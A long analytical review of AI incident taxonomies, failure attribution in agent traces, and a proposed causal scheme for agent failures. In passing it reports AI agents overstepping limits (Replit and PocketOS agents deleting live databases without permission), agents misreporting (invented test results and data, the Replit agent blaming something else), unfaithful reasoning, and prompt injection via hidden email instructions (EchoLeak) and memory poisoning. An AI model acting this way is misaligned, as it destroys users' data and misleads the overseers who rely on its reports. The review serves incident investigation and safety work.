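Annotators apply the three taxonomies after an incident has become public. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, designed a form for people who report incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 criteria, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, the submitter's details, the severity, the type of harm, and how the AI system was related to the incident.

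For that last criterion, submitters choose one or more of six categories, and can add their own. In three of them, the system was the main cause of the incident, was a secondary cause, or missed a problem it was supposed to handle ("failure to act"). The other three are misuse of the system or overreliance on it, breaches of the law, and mistakes by developers, operators or users ("human error").

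The list mixes observable behaviour with causes, as the older error schemes did. "Failure to act" is an observable omission, while "human error" covers causes such as a developer training the system on flawed data. If a fraud detector misses a theft because of flawed data, the submitter can tick both labels but has no field for stating that one led to the other. Optional criteria cover the training data, the model, unintended use and the interaction of several AI systems, each with room for a short explanation. A submitter could describe a whole causal chain in the free text, but nobody could count such chains without coding them again.

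The four schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Harm | Behaviour | Claimed cause | Links between causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Type, severity, victims, sector | The technology's part in the harm | Whether the behaviour led to the harm | None |
| GMF | None | The system's intended goal | Technical failure causes, known or potential | None |
| MIT | Area of risk; severity in the tracker | Partly, through areas such as false information | Entity and intent | None |
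| OECD | Type, severity, amount, people affected | Task, level of autonomy, description | Relation to the incident; data, model or misuse | Free text only |

When the links are missing, different accidents can look alike. Ezell and colleagues cite an example from the database's editors of two car accidents that involved the same vehicle and caused similar harms. One followed unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. An annotator could give both the same harm labels and even the same technical cause, a "distribution shift" between training and real conditions, but an engineer trying to prevent the next accident would need to know how they differed.

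### MAST and its successors

Researchers who run AI agents themselves have better evidence, because they can read the whole trace. The most widely used classification of agent failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Mert Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced in 2025. It covers systems in which several agents built on language models divide up a task. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the basis as more than 200 traces from seven software frameworks, which yielded 14 failure modes in three categories. The Berkeley team later published a dataset of more than 1,600 labelled traces, and the shares changed:

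| Category | Earlier share | Later share | Most frequent modes in the later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design, earlier called specification | 42% | 44% | Repeating a step (16%), unaware of when to stop (12%), disobeying the task specification (12%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | 32% | Actions that do not match the reasoning (13%), derailment (7%) |
| Verification of the task | 21% | 24% | Incorrect verification (9%), missing or incomplete verification (8%) |

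These are shares of all labelled failures, not of traces, because one trace can contain several failures. They also depend on which systems and tasks the researchers chose, so they do not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

Expert annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, much stronger agreement than DREAM's percentages can establish. They had the complete trace, while the road analysts had to infer what a driver had seen. They had also revised the definitions together between rounds of coding, so newcomers might agree less. As with DREAM, the figure measures agreement on the entries, not on the connections between them.

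Such connections are easy to imagine, because MAST's list also mixes appearances with causes. "Step repetition" is one of Hollnagel's simple phenotypes and is visible in the trace. "Unaware of termination conditions" is an inference about why an agent kept going, and "loss of conversation history" could explain either problem. A trace receives the same three labels whether losing the history made the agent forget the stopping condition and repeat a step, or the three problems arose separately. The heading "system design" also implies a cause, but an agent may repeat a step because the model is weak.

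Lists from industry also mix possible causes with their effects. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* reports a list by the company Latitude that includes both context overflow (the input exceeds what the model can process) and partial task completion, although the first could easily cause the second.

Later researchers have found cases that MAST does not cover. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that had to agree on a probability for the outcome of a prediction market and were drawn towards the midpoint. No single MAST mode fitted this failure. The paper describes the closest mode, 2.4, as agents reaching different interpretations of the same target, but MAST calls it "information withholding", so the same code can mean different things in different studies.

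*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that work for different people and keep their own private information. Two of its five failure modes in finding and delegating work have no counterpart in MAST. Three MAST modes (step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset) depend on a shared process and do not arise in these systems. They account for about a fifth of the labels in the later Berkeley data. A fall in "step repetition" after a company redesigns its agents might therefore mean only that the label no longer applies.

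Other researchers search the trace for the agent and step responsible for a failure. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) distinguishes this task from naming the type of failure.

### Microsoft's list of possible failures

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, used failure mode and effects analysis for *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). In this engineering technique, analysts list the ways each part of a system could fail and work forwards to the consequences. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* covers existing agents and designs that the company expected to see. It divides failures into safety and security failures, and separates those unique to agents from older ones that agents make worse.

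A list of this kind can include a failure before it has harmed anybody, which a database of incidents cannot. However, it doesn't show how often each failure occurs, and one listed failure can cause another. The 2025 list included "memory poisoning", in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's stored notes. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven modes after a year of further attacks, including "goal hijacking". Poisoned notes are one way to hijack an agent's goal, so an investigator who finds both has two separate labels for one short causal chain.

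### A causal framework for agent incidents

Ezell and colleagues come closest to CREAM. They borrow from the same human factors tradition, treating an incident as the end of a chain of causes, and sort those causes into three types:

| Type | Groups | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | 17 | A filter fails to remove malicious text |
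| Contextual factors | Information, tools, task definition | 12 | The user's instructions are vague |
| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making, action execution | 17 | The agent overlooks an error message |

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, and scaffolding is the code that connects the model to its tools and users. System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to the incident.

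The four cognitive groups closely resemble Hollnagel's observation, interpretation, planning and execution. Ezell and colleagues define the errors as observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as people do. But they assume that the functions occur in a fixed, repeating order, an assumption Hollnagel avoided in his network.

The framework has 46 entries, about as many as CREAM's list of 49 general causes. The main difference is that Ezell and colleagues link types of entries rather than individual entries, so any of the 29 system and contextual factors may lead to any of the 17 cognitive errors. That allows 493 combinations, and the framework gives an analyst no basis for considering one before another. It also has no stop rule. Its entries don't cover management, so a chain can reach a badly tested filter but not the release deadline that cut the testing short.

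Some causes may not fit a single entry. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later suggested that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, might together have caused the problem. Combinations of this kind led Hollnagel to develop FRAM.

### The records investigators need

Ezell and colleagues are most useful on evidence. They match each type of cause to the records that could confirm it, and separate what belongs in an incident report from what companies should keep in case investigators ask:

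| Record | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Every component's inputs and outputs, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation | Exact version, public documents, non-sensitive settings | Training details, a log of changes, secure access for reconstructing the incident |
| Tool information | The tool, its version and what it allowed the agent to do | Attempted actions, data returned, errors, and the tool's state before and after |

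EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found in 2025, shows why these records are needed. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The visible act is the same in both cases, as it was when the Hawaii officer sent the live alert.

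A model's written reasoning might settle the question, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Ordinary logs also have gaps. For example, if a browser agent's log consists of screenshots, investigators may not be able to tell whether the agent or the user accepted a data-sharing policy in an earlier session.

### The case for flat labels

When the evidence is this thin, there is a good case for not building causal trees at all. An annotator can label the harm in a two-paragraph news story, and readers will understand a label such as "financial loss", but a causal tree based on the same story would be mostly guesswork. A plausible but false causal chain is worse than none, because someone may spend money fixing the wrong thing.

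Labels are also easy enough to apply to every incident. CSET's careful double coding ended at about 300 incidents, while the MIT team's language model has classified 1,600. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident timeline* uses those labels to report that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. A government deciding whether to act on deepfake fraud can use these figures without knowing how any particular model works.

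Harm labels may also last longer than causal ones. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind current language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Injury and financial loss will still be useful categories after the technology next changes. Since people want different things from a database, several simple taxonomies may serve them better than one elaborate scheme.

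The argument is strong for labels of harm but weaker for labels such as "distributional bias" or "AI" as the main cause, which name a cause without showing the causal steps. GMF acknowledges this problem with its "potential" marker, but the MIT fields have nothing similar.

Incident counts can also mislead. The MIT researchers found that the proportion of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, but the number of such failures could still have risen. If there were 40 among 100 incidents in one year and 50 among 200 in a later one, the proportion would fall from 40% to 25%. News coverage adds bias too, because reporters are more likely to cover a faked video of a politician than an agent that quietly corrupts a spreadsheet.

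Flat labels are therefore a sensible choice for public databases. The reasons for using them mostly concern the evidence available, so they apply much less to a company that holds the full trace of its own agent's failure, or to a regulator that can demand it.

### Whether the law asks for causes

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues describe the European Commission's template, on which developers answer "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" Developers can leave the definitive root cause for the final report. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the accompanying code of practice, under which signatories would supply the chain of events and a root cause analysis. They add that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what evidence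 to use.

Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Providers must report an incident within 2 days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, within 10 days if somebody dies, and within 15 days otherwise. But the Act's duties for high-risk systems have been delayed until December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

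California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, but need not state its cause. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition of an incident.

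One part of that definition requires some causal analysis. Developers must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. They can observe a false statement in a log, but they have to infer what produced it to decide whether it was a deceptive technique or an ordinary mistake. The rest of the definition requires death, bodily injury or the materialisation of a catastrophic risk. An agent that deletes a customer's files would normally fall outside the definition, so the law will generate few records of everyday agent failures.

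Short deadlines make people more likely to report first impressions, which can be wrong, as they were in Hawaii. The Commission's staged reports leave room to correct them if the evidence survives. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. If a customer discovers an agent's mistake after the log has been deleted, investigators may be able to classify only the damage.

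## Locating the cause of a failed agent run, 2025 to 2026

If the log of a failed run survives, researchers can search it for the step that caused the failure, a task called failure attribution. Since 2025 they have mostly given this task to another AI model, because a log can be longer than several novels.

The usual definition is counterfactual, which means that it depends on what would have happened if one thing had been different. A step is decisive if correcting it, and then letting the agent continue, would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. In symbols, let Y be 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. Let τ be the failed run, and τ(i, t) the run that follows if component i acts correctly at step t. The candidates are:

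C = {(i, t) : Y(τ) = 0 and Y(τ(i, t)) = 1}

The decisive step is the member of C with the smallest t.

In this invented trace, an online shop's agent has to compensate a customer for a late delivery:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the customer's message | The order came nine days late |
| 2 | Search the policies for "late delivery" | Two policies, one of them withdrawn |
| 3 | Open the first policy | The withdrawn one, which grants 20% |
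| 4 | Look up the order | Price €90 |
| 5 | Refund €18 | Accepted |
| 6 | Email the customer | Sent |
| 7 | Declare the task complete | A check fails, because the current policy grants 10% |

The agent sends the wrong refund at step 5 and the check fails at step 7, but the decisive mistake is at step 3. If the agent had opened the current policy at that step, it would have refunded €9.

Correcting the amount at step 5 would also have worked, so step 3 meets the definition only because it comes earlier. A different search at step 2 might have prevented the failure, but step 2 is a candidate only if the original search was a mistake. The formula doesn't determine that, so somebody has to judge what the agent should have done, just as identifying one of Hollnagel's phenotypes requires a plan to compare the action with.

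Other definitions place the cause at a later step. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, looks for the last point where a fresh decision could still rescue the run, and Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* similarly looks for the moment when a run becomes unrecoverable. In the example, that is probably step 5, since the agent could have checked the policy's date before paying. Treating step 3 as the cause suggests removing old policies from the search results, while treating step 5 as the cause suggests checking refunds before they go out.

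### The 2025 experiments and how errors spread

The first benchmark for this task, Who&When, appeared in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, and experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. The best of three automated methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%. Part of the gap arises because a run has many more steps than agents.

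*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find and classify every error in a trace, whether or not it caused a failure. Human annotators had found 841 errors in 148 traces of research questions and software repairs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the research traces and 5% on the software traces when both the location and the type of error had to be right. Three of the eight models could not process the full software traces. Many of the errors were minor, with formatting mistakes and ignored instructions making up 42% of the total, so a high score would not have shown that a model could find the cause of a failure.

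*AgentDebug*, also from 2025, focuses on cascading failures, in which one root error spreads through the agent's later decisions. It sorts errors by whether they arise in memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. The method isolates the root error and gives the agent corrective feedback. Its accuracy was 17% higher than the strongest alternative's at identifying the step where the root error occurred, and 24% higher at getting the whole diagnosis right. With the feedback, agents' task success rose by 26% in relative terms, which would be an increase from 50% to 63%, for example.

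Errors can spread because later steps build on a wrong result, as the refund built on the withdrawn policy. *Error Trace Regression* describes how a planning error at step 3 can corrupt the next fifty steps before anything visibly fails. But a failed action can also do harm when no later step uses its result. To test this, *The Cost of Failure* (2026) inserted failed actions and their error messages into agents' histories. This lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting the same amount of neutral text did. A causal tree would need a separate link for this effect, like CREAM's entry for distraction.

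*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) analysed 486 failed runs in customer service and software engineering and found that the decisive error often occurred in the middle or towards the end of the run.

### Better scores and disputed answers

Newer models have since replaced all those tested in 2025. By June 2026, *FALAT* (2026), a method that searches a trace by following the dependencies between its steps, identified the exact step much more often. On Who&When, it was correct for 46.0% of runs by algorithm-assembled teams and 29.1% of runs by hand-built teams. ErrorProbe resembles retrospective CREAM even more closely. According to *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), it traces dependencies backwards from a visible symptom, then checks the candidate steps by running tools.

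These accuracy scores assume that each failure has one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts read 289 failed runs and marked every step that had helped to cause the failure. Of the marked steps, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% by just one. These figures imply that when one expert marked a step, the chance that a given colleague had also marked it was about 48%. Some disagreements came from different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept writing code first.

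Experts agree more when they have to choose one step. In *TRAJDEBUG*, at least two of three annotators chose the same step in 98.2% of the customer service runs and 91.9% of the software runs. But two out of three is a lenient standard. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Repair or Resample?* that at least two of three annotators agreed on the step in 95.9% of 536 failures, but all three did in only 73.9%. Agreement on the main type of failure was also moderate, with a kappa of 0.62, although the categories came from MAST, whose own annotators had reached 0.88.

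A model can also score well without understanding the failure. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites research in which always blaming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested a simple classifier that read each turn in isolation. The classifier tied with GPT-4.1 on one benchmark because it was better at spotting errors that researchers had inserted, though worse at spotting natural ones.

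Inserted errors have the advantage that researchers know the cause. To build *Who&When Pro*, researchers replayed successful runs up to a chosen step and then introduced an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept a run only if the error turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* found clues in them that gave the answers away.

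### Logs, stated reasoning and internal activity

Tool logs are the strongest evidence of what an agent did. Luan and colleagues describe an agent that answered a question about distance as though it had consulted a route planner, but the log showed that the planner had returned no result. Logs are less useful for explaining why an agent acted. They would show that the shop's agent opened the withdrawn policy, but not whether it overlooked the date or thought the date didn't matter.

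The model's written reasoning doesn't reliably fill that gap, because it sometimes doesn't match even the next action. In one trace from *TRAIL*, an agent wrote that it would call a search agent, but its code only printed the text of the request.

An agent's written reasoning may match its action and still leave out what influenced that action. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time on average, and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. The researchers could detect the hint's influence because they had asked the same question with and without it, but an investigator who relied on the written reasoning would have missed it in most of these cases. Both models are now old, and the rates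 may differ for current ones.

A third source is the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between reading its input and producing its output. Researchers can train tools to translate some of this activity into text. As of late 2026, these translations can give an investigator a useful lead, but they aren't reliable enough to establish a cause by themselves. If a translation suggested that the shop's agent had registered the policy's date, the investigator would still have to alter that part of the activity and see whether the agent chose differently. Outsiders can do this only with models whose weights are public, and they depend on the developer for other models.

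### Rerunning the event

An investigator can often restore an AI agent's files, messages and history from just before a step, change one thing, and let the agent continue. The same test was impossible with the Hawaii officer, because he would have had to hear a version of the recording without "this is not a drill" and with no memory of the alert.

*Aegis* (2025) used a simple version of this test on agents that had the information they needed but failed to use it correctly. The model could consistently perform the failed operation when the researchers presented it without the surrounding material, so they concluded that the model had been distracted by the extra context rather than incapable of the task. Baxter had only a pilot's account as evidence when he coded a distraction.

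A rerun needs a comparison, however, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck. Luan and colleagues used a setting intended to remove randomness, but complete reruns reproduced the original failure only 68% of the time. Shah explains that hosted models vary even at this setting because of arithmetic rounding and the way providers batch requests. Luan and colleagues raised the reproduction rate to 81% by feeding the agents their recorded results up to a chosen step.

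Restarting the whole task, even with criticism of the failed answer, fixed at most 37 of the 536 failures in up to three attempts. Making one targeted change at a suspicious step fixed 108, about three times as many, but still left 80% of the failures unrepaired.

Canale and Soulis built the comparison into their score. A model reads a failed run, then chooses one step and one replacement action. The original agent continues five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action, which serves as a placebo:

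causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

The study tested 13 models from 2026 on 62 failures in a simulated back office. Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at 51.3 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra reached 42.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 36.1, although the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. No difference between models was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. A placebo comparison is needed because replaying the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time.

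These results can't be compared directly with the 14.2% from 2025, because here a model gets credit for any action that rescues the run, regardless of where the experts would have placed the blame. In one 44-step run, for example, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the email to the customer was missing or incomplete at the final check.

| Diagnosing model | Step | Replacement action | Successes with replacement | Successes with original | Causal repair (points) |
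|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, GPT-6 Astra and five others | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Refund a larger amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

With only step 43 in the answer key, the Claude models' answer of step 34 would have counted as wrong, although correcting that step rescued the run in three of five attempts. Under the usual definition, step 34 could even be the decisive step, because it comes earlier. The definition assumes that a correction either works or doesn't, so it is unclear how to apply it to one that works 60% of the time. Five attempts are also too few to measure such a rate precisely.

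A successful repair doesn't prove that the replaced action caused the failure. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an effective intervention need not occur at the earliest cause. Similarly, a longer signal block would have prevented the Williamsburg Bridge collision, but the short block doesn't explain why the signals were missed.

Knowing that a run failed may also make diagnosis easier. In a second test, models watched each run as it unfolded, without knowing how it would end, and could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol's causal repair fell from 45.2 points to 30.6 on the same failures. Three other models showed no reliable difference, so the drop may reflect a weakness of one model rather than a general effect of hindsight.

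### What reruns leave unsettled

Random variation can make a step look like the cause of a failure when it isn't. If an investigator restarts the shop's agent at step 1, it may succeed because it happens to open the right policy at step 3, which has nothing to do with the message it read at step 1. Shah's rule of choosing the last step that still makes a difference is meant to solve this problem, and so is the placebo, which gives the agent the same second chance.

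Neither can explain chance. Suppose the agent opens the withdrawn policy in three out of ten reruns, and in none after somebody deletes it. The policy's presence clearly makes the error possible, but reruns can't show why the agent opened it in this particular run, and there may be no further reason to find.

Joint causes pose a different problem, because testing each step separately can count the same effect twice. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each has a 30% chance of going wrong when the agent repeats it. Repeating either step alone cuts the failure rate from 100% to 30%, so each appears responsible for 70 percentage points. These add up to 140 points, but repeating both steps lowers the rate by only 91, to 9%. Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a step's effect over every possible ordering of the steps. Keeping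 one step's bad result adds 21 points of risk if the other step is repeated and 70 if the other's bad result is also kept, an average of 45.5 for each step. In an artificial test with the same 91-point total, Shah's estimates were 44 and 45. The calculation divides responsibility fairly, but it doesn't show how the two steps combined to cause the failure.

If each of two mistakes was enough to cause the failure, correcting only one does not prevent it. If the shop's agent had also overlooked an earlier refund to the same customer, it would have paid too much even with the right policy, and it would have applied the wrong percentage even if it had noticed the refund. No single change fixes such a run unless somebody corrects the final amount directly, so the search for a decisive step may find nothing. A causal tree can record both mistakes as separate branches. Five of Canale and Soulis's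 62 failures were not repaired by any model, and some of these may have needed more than one change.

Rerunning one task also can't show whether the same cause affects other tasks. *ProbeAgent* (2026) therefore turns an explanation into new tasks and checks whether the agent makes the same error again. For example, an agent that analyses data but never exports the results may also fail to export the results of a database query. A file can also be missing because the agent tried to write it and failed, which looks the same to the user but needs a different repair. Baxter's added links were never tested this way.

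Investigators can't always restore the original situation. Refunds and emails have effects outside the agent, so Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools. Luan and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the relevant outside systems are reset, isolated or restored. A company could test the shop's agent on a copy of its database, but it couldn't rerun a conversation with a customer who has since learned of the mistake.

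Organisational causes are the hardest to trace. The benchmarks often exclude failures that began outside the agent. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) removed 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused them, and Canale and Soulis left out runs that ended in infrastructure errors. Excluding such runs makes sense for testing a diagnostic model, but a company would want to know about those failures too.

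Even when the agent did make the mistake, its trace records nothing from before the task began. An investigator can delete the withdrawn policy, rerun the task and confirm that the policy affected the result. To find out why the policy was still in the search results, the investigator has to ask the people who were supposed to remove it.

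## A linked scheme for AI agents, compared with flat labels

A rerun can test a suspected cause, but an investigator must first identify that cause, and a trace contains few clues about causes outside it. For accidents involving people, Hollnagel's tables help by listing where to look next. No published study appears to have used CREAM, HFACS or CAST to analyse an AI agent's failure, or to have compared a linked scheme with flat labels on the same agent failures. The case for applying CREAM to AI agents therefore rests on related proposals and lessons from individual incidents.

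### Accident analysis methods and AI so far

Ezell and colleagues came closest, with a framework modelled on HFACS, which sorts causes into four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. Their framework omits much of the first two levels, and they left their one case, EchoLeak, unresolved. But they show why it helps to separate types of cause. If a malicious web page makes an agent send private data to a stranger, the developer can improve the filter on the agent's inputs, and the company using the agent can block the page.

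*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes using CAST, though it is mainly about STPA, a related method for finding hazards before an accident. Both methods use a diagram of who controls what, so a developer that had already drawn one for STPA could start a CAST investigation quickly. The paper's examples of past CAST investigations include the Boeing 737 MAX, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis, but no AI system.

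*AUDITA* (2026) describes a system for recording what several agents did and dividing responsibility for a bad outcome among them. The record is meant to support a CAST analysis, which deliberately avoids blame, and also to show insurers and regulators who was responsible and to what degree. Soma's student project on automated-vehicle crashes is closer to a worked example, but it focused on the people involved.

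*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Leveson's criticism of event chains to AI. It warns that analysts who look for chains tend to isolate technical faults and operator errors and overlook the wider system. The same criticism would apply to a linked scheme for agents if its branches always ended at the model.

### Two deletions with the same labels

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted the live production database of an app that a customer was building. In April 2026, a coding agent in the program Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which provides reservation software to car rental firms. The MIT team's language model gave both incidents the same risk label and the same three causal labels, which appear in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* and *Incident 1469*.

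| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Risk label | Lack of capability or robustness | Lack of capability or robustness |
| Main cause | AI | AI |
| Intent | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| Timing | After deployment | After deployment |
| Agent's task | Building an app during a freeze on changes | Routine work in a staging environment (a test copy of the system) |
| Problem the agent met | Database queries returned nothing | Login credentials did not match |
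| Route to the live data | Testing and live use shared one database | A digital key gave access to more than the task needed |
| Backups | Survived | Deleted along with the database |

Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) describes the credential problem and reports that the agent tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume instead of asking for help. Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, later helped recover data.

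The two cases need different fixes. Separating the test database from the live one would have protected Replit's customer. A key with narrower permissions would have helped little, because any key that let the agent change the test data also let it change the live data. PocketOS already had a separate staging environment, but the agent's key also worked outside it. PocketOS needed a key limited to staging, and backups that the same command could not erase.

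A third case has a different chain. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, Google's Gemini CLI tried to create a folder, failed, and continued as if it existed. Its next commands overwrote all but one of the user's files. The database's editors list this as similar to the Replit incident, but the natural fix here is to check that the folder exists before moving anything. The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) combines the accidental deletion with a separate security flaw in the same program, so a count of the OECD's records would treat two problems as one.

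Finer labels, such as "shared database" and "excessive access", would distinguish Replit from PocketOS, so the pair is evidence against coarse labels more than against flat ones. But links can matter even when the labels are good. Suppose two incidents both have the labels "missing information", "wrong assumption" and "false statement". In one, an agent can't open the manual, assumes that no backup exists, and tells the user so. In the other, an agent assumes that its tests passed and tells the user, who has no other information about the tests and releases faulty software. Giving the agent the manual would prevent the false claim about backups, while the company could prevent the faulty release by having the test program report directly to the user. The three labels don't show which repair is needed, because missing information begins one chain and comes near the end of the other.

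### Which error modes suit an agent

CREAM's error modes describe how an operator handles controls, and some of them transfer to software better than others.

| Error mode | Example with an agent | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Deletes a live volume while working on a test system | Good |
| Timing, omitted | Does not check that a folder exists | Good |
| Timing, too early | Changes data before the user gives permission | Good |
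| Sequence, repetition | Repeats a completed step | Good |
| Duration | Keeps searching after finding the answer | Good, if the task has a clear end |
| Direction | Copies an empty test database over a full live one, instead of the reverse | Good, but narrow |
| Distance | Changes far more of a system than the task required | Only if "distance" means extent |
| Speed | Sends requests faster than a service accepts | Narrow |
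| Force | None obvious | Poor |

Ezell and colleagues mention a real case of going too far, in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes that left the machine unusable. Speed is a less useful category than the headlines suggest. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene, but a slower one would have been just as wrong.

False statements fit poorly into CREAM's error modes, because the method treats communication failures and missing information as causes of wrong actions, and the wrong actions are mostly things people do to equipment. An agent often produces text, so a false sentence can be the whole failure. An analyst could classify it as "sequence, wrong action", but that would group an invented test result with an unnecessary click. A scheme for agents needs an additional error mode, "statement", with one form for statements that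 contradict the record and another for statements that nothing in the record supports. An analyst can apply both without judging whether the agent was lying.

Ljung Aust and colleagues add that describing the error in physical terms, before its cause, makes it easier to resist arguing about fault. News reports about coding agents use phrases such as "goes rogue" and "lies". "Changed live data before receiving permission" describes the same event without assuming a motive.

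### Causes in the model, the tools and the organisation

The scheme below is an untested illustration. It lists twelve causes. An analyst may trace any error mode directly to overlooked information, a wrong assumption, a priority error, excessive access or an unenforced limit.

| Family | Cause | Meaning | Permitted antecedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Overlooked information | The agent does not use relevant information in its input | Unsuitable training |
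| | Wrong assumption | The agent acts as though something false were true | Overlooked information, misleading tool result, missing information, unsuitable training |
| | Priority error | The agent puts another aim ahead of the one it should follow | Wrong assumption, conflicting instructions, unsuitable training |
| Tools and software | Misleading tool result | A tool returns something false or ambiguous | Poor design or setup |
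| | Missing information | The agent has no access to something it needs | Poor design or setup |
| | Excessive access | The agent can change things outside its task | Poor design or setup |
| | Unenforced limit | A rule exists but no software blocks a breach | Poor design or setup |
| Organisation | Conflicting instructions | Two instructions cannot both be followed | None defined |
| | Unsuitable training | Training encouraged the behaviour or left a gap | Inadequate testing |
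| | Poor design or setup | Somebody built or configured a component badly | Inadequate testing, known risk left open |
| | Inadequate testing | Nobody tested for the problem before release | None defined |
| | Known risk left open | The organisation knew of the problem but had not fixed it | None defined |

The three entries for the model correspond to observation, interpretation and planning in CREAM. The scheme permits 15 of the 132 possible one-way links between causes, or about 11%. An analyst can still reach all twelve causes from an error mode, which DREAM's rule for additions does not guarantee. The error modes link directly to tools and software because otherwise the first step back from an agent's action would always lead to the model.

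The scheme deliberately omits "instruction not followed" as a cause. If an agent acts without permission, disobeying the instruction is part of the error itself, so it can't also explain the error. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* discusses this confusion between what makes up a category and what causes it, drawing on work by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. An analyst who coded disobedience as the cause would lengthen the tree without learning more about why the error happened.

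Each organisational entry should also name the organisation. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic made the model, Anysphere made Cursor, Railway ran the storage and PocketOS used them all. Labelling the main cause "AI" hides these separate roles. Ljung Aust and colleagues recommend limiting a scheme to factors that its users could do something about. PocketOS can't retrain Claude, so its analysts might stop at the model's behaviour and spend their time on keys and backups, while Anthropic's would go on to examine the model's training.

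### The Replit deletion, coded both ways

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies. In July 2025, he spent nine days building an app for it with Replit's agent, mostly by describing what he wanted in ordinary language. The project's instructions barred further changes without his explicit permission.

By 18 July, Lemkin was complaining about invented data and false test results. Then he found the database empty. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reproduces some of the agent's messages. In one, the agent wrote that the database appeared empty and suggested that something had cleared it since Lemkin's last visit. In another, it wrote that it had "panicked" at the empty database and run the command db:push without permission. It added that it had thought the command was safe because a database tool had reported "No changes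 detected".

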